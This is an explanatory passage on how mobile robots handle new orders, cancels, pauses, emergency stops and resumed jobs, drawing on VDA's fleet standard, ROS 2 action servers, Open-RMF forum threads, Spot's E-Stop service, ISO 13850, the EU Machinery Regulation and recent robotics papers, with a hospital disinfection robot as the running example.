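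Larger changes are planned but have no firm date. *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*, from April 2026, sets out six stages of redevelopment. The third stage rebuilds the existing job system without changing its interfaces. Only the fifth introduces a new system, which lets robots interrupt and resume actions within a job. The project began with hospital robots, for which interrupting a long job is especially useful. The thread list on Open Robotics' forum shows that users were still discussing how the new planner should assign jobs in October 2026.

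### Replace, reject, queue or run in parallel

Below the fleet manager, the robot's own programs also send each other jobs. In ROS, a program that carries out long-running work, such as driving to a point, is called an "action server". Other programs send it goals, and its developer decides how it handles a new goal that arrives while it is busy.

Many programmers have used a ready-made version, the simple action server, which handles one goal at a time. If a new goal arrives, the server cancels the old one and starts the new one. lorepieri (2021), in *Decline new goals in Action Server*, asked for a server that rejects new goals while it is busy. Nobody who replied knew of a finished one. One person explained that programmers who want a different rule have to write it themselves, using the full version of the software, which supports any rule.

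Suppose one action server on the hospital robot runs the whole disinfection round as a single goal, and staff send it a new goal to drive to the holding place. The four main rules would have these effects:

| Rule | The new goal | The disinfection round |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Starts as soon as the round's code has stopped | Ends early, and the remaining rooms stay undone unless another program sends them again |
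| Reject | Never runs, unless its sender tries again later | Continues as before |
| Queue | Starts after 35 minutes, or after 55 if the two waiting jobs are in the same queue | Continues to its end, ward included |
| Run in parallel | Starts at once | Continues, so the wheels may get conflicting commands |

Under the replacement rule, which seems best for corrections, any later goal can also replace the correction. Suppose now that the round is a program that sends the driving server a separate goal for each room. Staff send the goal to drive to the holding place, and it replaces the drive to room 3. The program is notified that its drive ended early, and either retries room 3 or moves on to room 4. Either way, it sends a new goal, which replaces the correction, and the robot turns round and resumes its work.

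The server has followed its rule each time by acting on the latest goal. To make the correction last, staff would have to stop both the goal and the program that sends the goals. Another remedy is to let only one program command the robot at a time, as Boston Dynamics does with a lease on its four-legged robot Spot.

Rejecting new orders protects the round from accidental interruptions and from other programs' requests for less important work. But it also blocks corrections, and the refusal may be hard to see. In Biggs and colleagues' design, a server publishes the status of only the goals it has accepted, so a refusal is reported only to the program that sent the goal. If that program ignores the reply, an operator watching the list of goals will see a disinfection round in progress and no sign that anyone tried to stop it. A robot that follows VDA's standard at least reports the refusal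 to the fleet manager.

A queue inside the action server keeps the correction, but adds another place where it can wait. Even if the fleet manager has put the correction at the head of its own list, the server may put it at the back of its queue. Programmers can avoid this by letting the server hold only the running goal and keeping all waiting jobs in the fleet manager, where staff can still reorder or delete them.

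Running goals in parallel suits work that uses different parts of the robot, such as flashing a warning light while driving. Two driving goals would need the same wheels, so parallel goals are a poor way to redirect a robot. They might suit the ban on the ward, though, because a separate program could hold the list of forbidden areas for as long as necessary while the round continues. This would work only if the driving software checked that list before each movement.

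A programmer could also combine the rules, so that the robot's software replaces the running goal if the new one has a higher priority and rejects the new one otherwise. ROS 2 allows this but has no standard field for priority, so the programmer would have to add one to the goal and make sure that every program fills it in accurately. VDA's order message also lacks a priority field. Even if a fleet manager ranks its jobs, the rank may be lost by the time a job reaches the robot, whose software then can't distinguish a correction from a routine delivery.

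With such a field, the correction in the hospital could outrank the round. The goal to drive to the holding place would replace the drive to room 3, and the server would reject the drive to room 4. But the protection would end once the robot reached the holding place, because that would complete the high-priority goal. The server could then accept the next goal from the round, which could send the robot into the ward. To prevent this, the correction would have to stay active until staff lifted it, and the programmer would have to decide whether the round should wait, skip the ward or end.

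## Why can a cancel command fail, and what stops the robot then?

If a busy robot refuses new orders, the direct remedy is to cancel its current job. But a cancel is only a message. Before it has any effect:

1. The message has to reach the robot.
2. A program on the robot has to read it.
3. That program has to accept it.
4. The code that runs the job has to respond by stopping.

After that, the motors may still complete the short series of movements the software has already computed. This usually takes a moment, but if any of the four steps fails, the robot may keep working until the job is done.

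### When the cancel does not arrive

In VDA's standard, the fleet manager cancels an order by sending a command named cancelOrder. It sends this on a separate channel for commands that robots should carry out immediately, so the command does not wait behind the order's actions. However, this channel uses "best effort" delivery, which means the sender transmits a message once and gets no confirmation that it arrived. VDA describes cancellation as unreliable because of these limits on communication.

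The fleet manager can partly make up for lost messages by resending the cancel command, since a second copy does no harm if the robot has already stopped. If one message in 20 gets lost, and each loss is independent, three attempts will all fail only once in 8,000 times. But losses often aren't independent. For example, a robot in a lift with no Wi-Fi will miss every attempt and carry on to the end of its base (the released part of its route).

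The fleet manager can at least detect that the robot is out of reach. Messages about the connection use a stricter kind of delivery, in which the sender repeats a message until the receiver acknowledges it. If a robot drops off the network unexpectedly, the server that relays messages notifies the fleet manager. A well-designed fleet manager would then warn staff that the cancel may not have arrived, so that someone could stop the robot by hand.

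A robot that receives a cancel command reports the command's status as RUNNING, FINISHED or FAILED. FAILED can mean that the robot had nothing to cancel or that it is working on a different order from the one named in the command. Suppose the robot has just finished the disinfection round, order 1234, and accepted order 1235, a delivery to a ward that staff want it to avoid. If staff then cancel order 1234, the command fails because the order numbers don't match, and the robot reports a low-level warning and continues to the ward.

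The fleet manager could leave the order number out of the cancel command, and the robot would then cancel whatever order it has. But if the fleet manager repeats that command, the second copy could arrive after the robot has accepted the replacement order and cancel the replacement. Including the order number and checking which order the robot is working on seems safer.

The list of remaining points in the robot's reports shows whether a cancel has worked, because the robot empties the list when it cancels an order. The order number alone doesn't show this, because the robot keeps reporting the old number afterwards. Delivery of these reports isn't guaranteed either, but the robot sends one at least every 30 seconds, and the fleet manager can ask for one sooner.

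### Actions that have to finish first

Under the standard, a robot that plans its own route must stop driving as soon as possible after a cancel command. A robot that follows fixed lines may first drive on to the next point. Both kinds drop the actions they haven't started and end any running actions if they can.

Some actions cannot be cancelled, perhaps because stopping would leave a load half lifted. The robot completes these actions, and until they end, the cancel command's status is RUNNING and the robot still counts as busy.

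Suppose the hospital robot takes 6 minutes to disinfect a room, and this action cannot be cancelled. If the cancel arrives 1 minute after the robot starts on a room, it works for 5 more minutes. If the maker built the whole round as a single action, it works for the remaining 35 minutes. Sending the cancel again makes no difference, because the robot has already accepted it.

Pausing may stop the wheels sooner than cancelling. Every robot that follows the standard has to support it, and a robot can pause before it reaches the next point. The fleet manager could pause a line-following robot and then cancel its order. But some actions don't allow pausing either, and the pause command travels over the same unreliable channel as the cancel command.

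Staff standing next to the robot can switch it to manual mode, which clears the order without any message from the fleet manager. Even this can take time, because the robot must not report manual mode until the order's actions have ended.

### Cancelling in ROS 2 is a request

When a program asks a ROS 2 action server to cancel a goal, the server's code first accepts or rejects the request. The sample server in *'Goal failed to cancel' in ROS 2 Rolling* accepts every cancel request, but a programmer can write a server that rejects them. If the server accepts, the goal enters the CANCELING state. According to *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, this state is useful for any clean-up the server may need to do.

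ROS 2 does not force the job to end when the server accepts a cancel. The code that runs the job has to check regularly for a cancel, stop the robot, and then mark the goal as cancelled. If the code checks several times a second, the robot can respond almost at once. If it checks only between rooms, the robot may spend another 6 minutes disinfecting. If the programmer forgot to include a check, the robot finishes the whole round.

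An operator can therefore mistake an accepted cancel for a completed one. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software can send goals to ROS 2 robots, lists four possible replies to a cancel: the server has accepted it, the server has rejected it, the goal is unknown, or the goal has already ended. MathWorks' example program prints "Goals cancelled" when the server accepts the cancel, although the reply lists the goals as "canceling". An operator's screen should show that the robot is still stopping until the server reports that the goal has ended.

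MathWorks also has a command to cancel all goals, but it cancels only the active goals that the same client sent. A nurse who used such a command on a tablet could leave a goal from the fleet manager running.

### When the job keeps the cancel from being read

A cancel can also reach the right computer and sit there unread because the program that should read it is busy with the job.

amalnanavati (2024), in *Asynchronous ROS2 Action Cancellation*, reported this problem in a web app that could send goals to an action server but couldn't cancel them in time. The app used rosbridge, a program that passes messages between ROS and outside software such as web pages. When rosbridge read a message containing a goal, it forwarded the goal and then waited for the whole job to end before reading the next message. Any cancel that arrived in the meantime had to wait until there was nothing left to cancel.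 If a nurse had started the 40-minute disinfection round this way and tried to cancel it after 5 minutes, rosbridge would have read the cancel 35 minutes later.

rosbridge already had an option to handle each goal in a new thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the other parts. This leaves rosbridge free to read the next message while the job runs. Another user tried the option and could cancel goals immediately, but then ran into a different problem. This user had been clicking on a map to give the robot a series of points, which it visited one by one. With the option on, each click redirected the robot to the newest point. By holding back messages, rosbridge had been acting as a queue, and without that queue each new goal replaced the last.

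The user next tried giving only the cancels their own thread. This failed because rosbridge still read each cancel after the goals ahead of it, so the cancel reached its thread too late. Finally, the user turned the option on, kept the queue of points in the web app, and let cancels bypass that queue.

rosbridge's developers have probably fixed the original problem. In the changelog for rosbridge's server package, ROS (2025) lists a change from February 2025 that makes new threads the default for goals. The changelog for the accompanying library, also from ROS (2025), lists a fix for cancelling in the same release. Neither entry mentions amalnanavati's report, and a settings file listed by ROS still has the option switched off, so operators should test a cancel on the version they have installed. They should also test what happens when they send several goals in a row, because an app that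 relied on the accidental queue may now skip some of them.

Cancelling can also fail for goals that haven't started yet. märve (2022), in *Canceling queued action goals*, wrote an action server that handles goals one at a time, sent it two goals, and cancelled the second while the first was running. The server never ran its code for handling cancels, and it started the second goal when the first finished. These test goals only computed a sequence of numbers. On a hospital robot, the same fault would start a job that staff had already cancelled.

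märve's post gives neither a cause nor a fix. The behaviour is what one would expect if the first goal kept the server from reading the cancel, although a fault in the tool that sent the cancel could also explain it.

### Threads and callback groups

In ROS 2, part of the program called an executor runs a function, or "callback", for each incoming message. Hello Robot's *avoiding deadlocks race conditions* explains that an executor has one thread by default, which works well for short callbacks. But if the goal callback runs the entire disinfection round, the executor can't run the cancel callback until the round is over.

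The usual remedy has two parts. clyde (2022) found both in ROS's example servers, which can process a cancel while a goal is running:

- An executor with several threads can run more than one callback at a time.
- A "reentrant" callback group permits the callbacks in it to overlap.

Adding only the threads may help little. Wimble Robotics' *executors callback groups and concurrency* explains that callbacks belong by default to a "mutually exclusive" group, which runs one callback at a time however many threads there are. In such a group, the cancel command still has to wait for the round to finish.

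Reentrant groups can also be risky because they let the same callback run twice at once. ROS's *Using Callback Groups* recommends them for servers that need to process several goals in parallel. A driving server should process only one goal at a time, so its programmer has to let a cancel run alongside a goal but prevent a second goal from running at the same time.

Even with both parts in place, a cancel can be late. If long jobs occupy every thread, the cancel has to wait for one of them to finish. Python threads also take turns doing heavy computation, so a demanding job may slow down the code that reads the cancel. A quick test with one short job won't reveal these delays. A better test is to cancel a long job halfway through, when the robot is as busy as it will ever be, and measure how long the robot takes to stop.

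### Cancel, kill and interrupt in Open-RMF

Open-RMF has three commands for taking a robot off a job, but only interrupt lets the sender resume it. Cancel and kill both end the job, and kill also skips any further phases, such as getting rid of the load.

selvavignesh-2206 (2023), in *Kill task vs Cancel Task*, tried cancel and kill and saw no difference, except in the status that Open-RMF recorded. Both sent the robot to the same place. An Open-RMF developer, aaronchongth, explained that a user normally cancels a job, while the fleet adapter (the program that connects a particular fleet to Open-RMF) kills one that can't proceed, for example because a box is blocking the corridor. selvavignesh-2206's fleet adapter used the cancel function in place of kill. An operator who needs a robot to stop without any further phases should therefore check what the adapter actually does with each command.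 The web dashboard offered only cancel at the time, so an operator who wanted to kill a job had to do it some other way.

An ordinary cancel may not keep a robot out of a ward. If the cancel triggers further phases that include returning supplies to a storeroom in that ward, the robot will go there because staff cancelled the job. Killing the job avoids this trip, but someone then has to deal with the supplies. An interrupt only postpones the rest of the job, including any trip to the ward, until the robot resumes.

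The code published by ROS also includes a "skip" command, which takes the number of a single phase. Staff could use it to skip the ward that is off limits and keep the rest of the disinfection round, which is closer to what they want than ending the whole job. This works only if whoever wrote the job gave each ward its own phase.

### A stop that works when messages fail

A cancel has to get through before it can stop a robot. Boston Dynamics' Spot has a software stop that works the other way round: the robot's motors stay on only while certain messages keep arriving. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how it works:

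1. A program tells the robot how many "endpoints" to expect and how long each may go without checking in. An endpoint is a program, for example on an operator's laptop, that can stop the robot.
2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. The robot gives the endpoint a number, called a challenge. At its next check-in, the endpoint must return that number with every binary digit flipped.
4. If the answer is correct, the robot restarts that endpoint's countdown and sends a new challenge. A wrong answer doesn't restart the countdown.
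5. If any endpoint's countdown runs out, the robot turns off power to its motors.

An endpoint can also request a stop when it checks in. The CUT level turns off motor power immediately, while SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before cutting power.

The changing challenge prevents a program from keeping the motors on by repeating an old message. A correct answer shows that the connection works in both directions and that the program at the other end can respond, but not that anyone is watching the robot. A program could also keep answering challenges in one thread after its stop button had frozen in another, so developers should make sure that both fail together.

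When the connection is lost, Spot loses motor power once the countdown runs out, while a robot that follows VDA's standard drives on to the end of its base. Spot's approach is safer if the danger comes from the robot moving without supervision, but a brief Wi-Fi fault can leave the robot stopped in a corridor. VDA's approach keeps the fleet moving through such faults but leaves the robot temporarily unreachable.

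The protection Spot's stop gives depends on the length of its countdown. With a 5-second countdown, a robot walking at 1 metre per second could cover 5 metres after its last successful check-in before the stop began. Shorter countdowns reduce this distance but cause more unnecessary stops. The main endpoint, whose connection the robot's firmware checks, can have a countdown as long as 65,530 seconds. With that setting, a lost connection would not trigger a stop until more than 18 hours later, although an operator who was still connected could ask for one at any time.

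Since version 3.3 of the software, customers have also been able to run Spot without the service. Up to version 3.2, the robot would not power its motors unless someone had set the service up.

There is a gentler safeguard of the same kind. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises programmers to send Spot short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops moving if the program crashes. This leaves the motors on, so the robot doesn't fall. It covers a crashed program but not one that is working normally and sending the wrong commands. (A lease, the exclusive right to command the robot, also lapses if its holder stops renewing it.)

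### What the rules require of an emergency stop

VDA's standard is explicitly not a safety standard, so its cancel command cannot replace an emergency stop. Under ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without interfering with protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It must therefore work regardless of a job's priority or any setting that prevents software from cancelling an action.

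Once someone triggers the stop, it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may affect the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. ISO also wants designers to ensure that people can decide to press the button without having to consider the consequences.

According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, a stop button may cover part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines, and people standing at the button must be able to tell which. A button on the disinfection robot would normally stop only that robot. A wall button for the whole fleet would be useful if staff couldn't tell which robot was causing the danger, but it would also stop any robots in lifts or in front of fire doors.

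The EU has its own rules in the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). Its safety annex, published by EUR-Lex (2026), distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- A normal stop brings the machine safely to a halt and then cuts the energy to its motors.
- An operational stop leaves the energy on, but the machine has to monitor and maintain the stop.
- An emergency stop has to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. As in ISO 13850, it must stay in force until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

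The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection. Its section on these three stops does not apply to a machine's "travelling function". Separate rules cover how a mobile robot brakes and stops while it travels. An autonomous machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people and obstacles near it, or both, depending on the risk. A hospital corridor is hard to enclose, so a robot there would presumably rely on detection.

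Under the regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, and a lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if they don't detect a validation signal within a set time, which is close to how Spot's check-ins work. That rule does not cover autonomous machines, whose control systems must perform the safety functions by themselves.

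The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent", so a short gap in the connection may be acceptable, but a robot that continues a disinfection round for 35 minutes out of contact would be harder to justify.

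The regulation is stricter for machines that operate with some autonomy and change their behaviour as they learn. It must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The requirement doesn't set a time limit or specify what counts as a correction, but a safety correction that waits in a queue for 35 minutes seems hard to reconcile with "at all times".

### What an emergency stop leaves unsolved

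Cutting the power is not always safe. A wheeled robot usually stands still without power, but Spot needs its motors to stay upright, and Boston Dynamics warns that it drops if they lose power abruptly. The company recommends SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible, which lets the robot sit down before the power is cut but takes longer to stop it. On stairs or next to a patient, neither SETTLE_THEN_CUT nor an immediate cut is clearly safe. Operators may then hesitate to press the button, and ISO wants designers to prevent that hesitation.

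A robot with an electromagnetic gripper will also drop its load if the gripper loses power, which EU rules forbid. ISO notes that devices such as magnetic chucks and brakes may need to keep running during an emergency stop. The designer therefore has to separate the power that moves the robot from the power that holds the load.

An emergency stop leaves the robot where it is, so a robot that stops in a lift blocks the lift until someone arrives to reset the button. The fleet manager's start commands have no effect until then, and the robot may keep its lock on the zone. If a robot is in the wrong place but not about to hurt anyone, the remote command to move to a safe position is more useful than an emergency stop.

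Stopping a robot doesn't necessarily cancel its job. VDA's standard lists the events that make a robot clear its order, which include a cancel command and a switch to manual mode but not an emergency stop. If staff press the emergency stop button to keep the hospital robot out of the ward, the robot probably still has the rest of its round in memory. It could continue towards the ward after someone resets the button and restarts it. Staff therefore also need to cancel the order, and confirm that the robot has cleared it, before they let the robot move again.

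## When is it unsafe to interrupt a job, and can the robot resume it?

An emergency stop has to work at any moment. Most corrective instructions are less urgent, and it is often better to let the robot put down a load, clear a doorway or finish a movement before it responds. But each step the robot is allowed to finish first delays the correction further. After the robot responds, its software also has to determine whether to resume the unfinished job or drop it.

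### Halting and being free for another job

A robot may be able to halt without being ready to start another job. Some examples from a hospital:

| What the robot is doing | Can it halt at once? | Can it start another job at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along a wide corridor with nothing on board | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying a tray of medicines | Yes, if it brakes gently | Only if the new job leaves room for the tray |
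| Passing through a fire door | Yes, but it then blocks the door | Yes, if the new job takes it out of the doorway |
| Running on two legs | Not always | Only once it has steadied itself |

In July 2024, Open-RMF user cihattalat wanted a robot to drive to point A, wait for someone to load it, and take the load to point B (*Waiting time between two stations for the delivery robot*). The user's older fleet software could not do this in one job, so a developer suggested using two, with the robot waiting at A until the second arrived. But while the loaded robot was waiting, another user's job came in, and the robot carried the load to the wrong place.

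Nothing interrupted a running job here, because the software treated the robot as free. Splitting long jobs shortens the wait for urgent ones, but a split between loading and unloading allows an interruption while the robot is still carrying its load. The developer then recommended a single job with a waiting phase in the middle. When cihattalat tried that, the robot stayed in the waiting phase and never went to the second point.

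Legged robots can't always stop safely. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained software to bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standstill, along with two estimators of whether the attempt will succeed. If either estimator predicts failure, the robot goes into a damped fall instead of trying to stay upright. In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on recordings of human movement. It worked more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second, but became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

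They also triggered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 simulated movements, such as walking, dancing and running, ten times each. Forty-five movements never led to a failure, and three always did. Whether a humanoid can stop therefore depends on its exact state when the command arrives, which a fixed label on the job can't capture.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prediction to stop the robot earlier. Its monitor continuously estimates the chance that a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor triggers the stop itself, before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. This robot should seldom have to delay a correction until it regains its balance, although a strict threshold will also cause some unnecessary stops.

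### Three interruption modes

For most jobs, a simpler scheme may be enough. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, present software that fits new instructions into a household robot's running plan. Each step of the plan has one of three modes:

- **Immediate:** the robot can pause the step at any time. Examples are walking between two tables and putting a block into a basket.
- **Safe point:** the robot continues to the next stable stage and pauses there. When it swaps the items on two plates, it can pause after placing each item. When it puts a block into a drawer, it can pause after opening the drawer, after placing the block and after closing the drawer.
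- **Uninterruptible:** the robot has to finish the step. Examples are putting a ball into a can that it holds in its other hand, and hanging a roll of tape on a peg.

The software identifies safe points from the gripper's state and the number of completed stages. A paused step resumes from what the robot's camera shows at that moment.

These modes mainly describe whether halting is dangerous. Sorting objects into baskets counts as immediate because a pause does no harm. But if the robot is holding a block and the new job needs both hands, it presumably has to put the block down first.

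### Merging a new instruction into the plan

CIRRA handles an ordinary new request as follows:

1. A language model checks whether the request names one clear action and one clear place. If not, the robot asks the user and suggests possible answers.
2. The software breaks the request into steps.
3. The mode of the running step determines the earliest moment at which the plan can change.
4. The software divides the existing plan into visits, each of which starts with a move to some location. For each new step, it looks for the earliest visit to the right place.
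5. If an identical step is already waiting in that visit, the software reuses it. Otherwise, the language model checks whether the new step conflicts with the rest of the visit. If it does, the software tries a later visit. If it doesn't, the model scores every possible position for the new step, and the software picks the best.

Suppose a hospital robot is due to visit room 4, and a nurse asks it to pick up an empty tray there. CIRRA would add the tray to that visit and save a trip. A request that fits no planned visit waits. An emergency, or an explicit order to do something first, preempts the plan as soon as the running step's mode allows.

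The language model can't delete or reorder any step already in the plan. This protects earlier users' jobs from a model that rewrites too much, but it makes CIRRA a poor tool for corrections such as keeping the robot out of a ward, which requires removing steps. An instruction that contradicts the plan may also come too late. If the plan is to throw away the tray in room 4 and a nurse asks the robot to take that tray to the kitchen, the conflict check would reject the visit and the software would look for a later one, after the tray had been thrown away.

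Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on CHIRP, a set of 120 written household scenes in which a request arrives in the middle of a job. The software has to choose whether to merge the request into the plan, queue it, ask a question or preempt the plan. Many scenes come in pairs that have almost the same wording but different correct responses, because the robot is in a different place in each.

With a small language model, CIRRA chose the expected response in 74.2% of scenes, compared with 59.2% for a model that simply picked one of the four responses and 44.2% for the best method that rewrites the plan. Of CIRRA's 31 errors, 28 came from misreading the request, and most errors led to an unnecessary question instead of a wrong action. CIRRA's score rose to 91.6% with a larger model. The rewriting methods often damaged the existing plan, and one dropped or reordered waiting steps in 84 of the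 120 scenes.

CIRRA scored 100% when the researchers gave it a correct reading of every request, but the score is less impressive because they wrote the expected responses according to CIRRA's own rules. Only 12 scenes in CHIRP call for preemption, and none of the expected responses is to cancel or forbid something. CHIRP therefore tests adding chores to a plan reasonably well, but barely tests corrective instructions.

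In 125 trials on a real Unitree G1 with two tables and eight manipulation skills, CIRRA always switched at the moment the running step's mode required, while the rewriting methods did so in at most 51.6% of trials on average. CIRRA also produced a fully correct schedule in 95.6% of trials, 32 percentage points more than the best other method.

The rewriting methods couldn't take the modes into account, so the timing result mainly shows that software given labels can follow them. It doesn't show that the labels are right. The researchers also left out trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object, although a failed grasp is a common way for a real job to get stuck.

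### Why one priority number is not enough

*TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) uses ideas from operating systems to run several jobs on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Most of the robot's skills check for pause and stop signals while they run, and must stop within a bounded time. A few, such as standing up, are "atomic", which means the software can't interrupt them.

TypeGo also distinguishes two things that can happen to a job after another has displaced it:

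- **Interrupt and return:** the robot makes a short detour, for example to engage with a person who has walked into view, and then automatically resumes the old job.
- **Replace without return:** a user gives a new instruction, and the robot drops the old job for good.

A single priority number can't specify whether the robot should resume an interrupted job. Suppose the hospital's disinfection robot receives two instructions during a round, "let this bed past" and "stop the round, the ward is closed". Both should outrank the round, so staff give both a priority of 9. The robot leaves the round in both cases, but it should return only after the first. The job system therefore needs a separate field for what happens to the interrupted job.

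TypeGo decides whether to resume an interrupted job based on who started the new one. If the robot's own software started the new job, the old job resumes. If a user started it, the old job ends unless the user asks for it to continue. This seems sensible for a robot with one user, but in a hospital, a pharmacist's request for a routine delivery could end a cleaner's disinfection round.

CIRRA does the opposite by default and returns to the rest of the old plan after every preemption. If staff send the robot away because a ward has closed, that default would take it back to the ward. If the robot drops a job by mistake, someone can request it again, but resuming a job by mistake can put the robot where it should not be. When an instruction doesn't make clear whether to resume the old job, the robot should probably keep it paused and ask staff.

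Chen and colleagues measured how much time TypeGo's switching adds to a ball search that normally takes about 35 seconds. They ran each task ten times.

| What happened during the search | Time added |
|---|---|
| A user told the robot to stop, check what was on its left and then resume | 1.42 seconds |
| A user asked how many places the robot had explored, which it could answer while moving | 0.15 seconds |
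| A person suddenly appeared in front of the robot and triggered a reflex to avoid them | 0.05 seconds |

These three figures exclude the time the extra activity itself takes when the search has to pause for it. Of the 1.42 seconds, 1.20 went on replanning the next few actions after the detour and 0.22 on scheduling. Total times varied by about 2 seconds between runs, so the two smaller figures are hard to tell from zero. All three figures measure how much later the robot finished, not how quickly it responded or stopped.

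The earlier calculation of waiting times left out any time the robot loses when it leaves a job and returns. With one urgent job an hour, an extra second or two per interruption would hardly change the result, but repeating work could change it much more. If the robot leaves a room 5 minutes into a 6-minute disinfection and has to start the room again, it loses those 5 minutes plus the time to drive back.

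### Picking up an unfinished job

Resuming a job requires a record of how far the robot got and a check that the remaining steps still make sense. Open-RMF has tools for recording progress. According to ROS, a running job can issue numbered backups of its state, and the software keeps only the latest. Operators can also "rewind" a job to an earlier phase that needs repeating. The job may go back further than they asked if that phase depends on an earlier one.

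The right response to an interruption also changes during a job. A delivery robot can leave if it has not yet picked up its load, but may need to return the load first if it has. Open-RMF's *rmf_task* lets users specify a different response to cancellation or interruption for each phase of a job. In *Task Error Handling*, a thread started by ItamarEliakim-R (2024), a maintainer suggested using the cancellation responses to handle errors as well.

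A saved record doesn't show what has changed since the robot left. Someone may have moved a bed in front of the door, or put a patient into a room that was empty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes between removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for reaching the goal, and continuing the job. A robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to finish the job. The survey therefore recommends checking the robot and its surroundings again before reusing an old plan.

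Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, built a large test of this ability, called PIFR. It contains 80,417 simulated episodes, of which 74,223 are for training and 6,194 for evaluation. In each, a robot has to find a series of objects indoors, and new tasks interrupt the series in one of three patterns:

- **Single:** the robot starts series A, does series B, and returns to A.
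- **Repeated:** it starts A, does B, returns to A, does C, and returns to A again.
- **Nested:** it starts A, then starts B, does C, returns to B, and finally returns to A.

A step counts as a success if the robot stops within 25 centimetres of a valid viewpoint for its target. The table gives results for PIFR-Rank, the researchers' own method, on kinds of target included in its training. Each pair of figures gives the success rate for the first step after switching to an inserted task, then the rate for the first step after returning to an interrupted one.

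| How the task describes the target | Single | Repeated | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a particular object | 22.5% / 31.4% | 12.5% / 25.0% | 11.3% / 13.2% |
| The type of object | 49.0% / 49.0% | 47.2% / 46.2% | 43.8% / 50.0% |
| A type, a description or a picture | 44.9% / 58.2% | 38.0% / 55.0% | 48.0% / 60.0% |

Even the best of these rates is too low for a hospital, but interruptions don't seem to be the main reason. With a single interruption, the success rates over all steps were 26.7%, 51.7% and 50.0% for the three rows, so the robot did about as well just after returning to a task as it did in general. It had difficulty finding the objects throughout.

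The overall success rate can still hide problems with resuming. When the task gave the type of object, PIFR-Rank had a higher success rate than an older method, MTU3D, over all steps after a single interruption (51.7% against 49.6%), but a lower one on resumed steps (49.0% against 56.1%). Returns from nested interruptions could also fail often. When the task described particular objects, PIFR-Rank succeeded in only 1.9% of returns from C to B, compared with 24.5% from B to A. The 1.9% may well represent a single success in about 50 attempts, so the exact figure means little.

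PIFR doesn't test whether a robot can remember what it was doing before an interruption, because the software repeats the instruction for the next unfinished step when the robot returns to a series. It also doesn't test corrections that must take effect at once, such as telling a robot not to enter the room it is driving towards, because the robot always finishes its current step before switching. In no episode does the new instruction make the old task wrong, so the robot never has to decide whether to resume.

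### An interrupted robot is still an obstacle

Other robots need to know what an interrupted robot is going to do. In *Why the robot becomes inactive when the task is interrupted*, an Open-RMF user describes a test, apparently in simulation, that ended in a collision:

1. The user sent robot A to a destination and interrupted its job on the way. Robot A stopped where it was.
2. Open-RMF marked robot A as inactive.
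3. The user gave robot B a job whose shortest route led through the place where robot A was standing.
4. Robot B drove into robot A.

A maintainer replied that this was expected. When someone interrupts a robot, Open-RMF treats the robot's activity as unknown and removes the robot from the traffic schedule. A fleet adapter can use an experimental function to report that the robot is holding its position, but the demonstration adapters don't use it. On real robots, sensors would probably prevent the collision, but robot B might still get stuck behind robot A.

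The software does not predict the movements of an interrupted robot, understandably, since a person may be steering it by hand. But this leaves the robot's floor space free in the schedule, although an interrupted robot is at least as likely to be in the way as a working one. It would be safer to keep the robot's last known position blocked by default until it reports a new one.

The opposite error also occurs. In *Does RMF handle paused/interrupted robot?* (2021), ejalaa12 asked what happens when a manufacturer's own system pauses a robot. The maintainer explained that Open-RMF treats the pause as a delay, as if the robot were trying to move again. Other robots may then wait for it to move, even if an operator has parked it for an hour. So the traffic system needs the robot's location and a rough estimate of how long it will stay there.

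Interrupting a robot doesn't clear its queue. In *How to make robot inactive when its task is canceled*, a maintainer explains that a fleet adapter can take a robot out of Open-RMF's control, but the robot's waiting jobs stay queued unless someone cancels them. The dispatcher can also keep assigning it new jobs unless the adapter also decommissions the robot. A waiting delivery to an off-limits ward could therefore still go ahead once Open-RMF regains control.

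### Who may mark a step uninterruptible?

An urgent job can be blocked for as long as the longest uninterruptible stretch, so whoever marks a step uninterruptible also decides how long a correction may have to wait.

In both CIRRA and TypeGo, developers decide which steps can't be interrupted. They know best whether the robot can let go of a can halfway through a movement. But they can easily make a step uninterruptible by accident. In TypeGo, for example, a skill counts as atomic if its code doesn't accept pause and stop signals. It would be safer to require developers to mark atomic skills explicitly and give a reason, and to reject any skill that neither has the mark nor accepts the signals.

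Developers also don't know the building where the robot will work. CIRRA treats walking as immediate, which is reasonable between two tables in a laboratory. In a hospital, a robot that halts in a fire door or at the entrance to a lift creates a new problem. The people who run the site should be able to mark places where a robot must not stop for an ordinary interruption. The robot should pause for one only when both its current step and its location allow it.

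Users who submit jobs should probably not be able to mark them uninterruptible. If every department marked its own jobs this way, preemption would stop working, just as priority does when every job is "high". A user could still describe the load as fragile and let the robot's software work out where the robot can pause.

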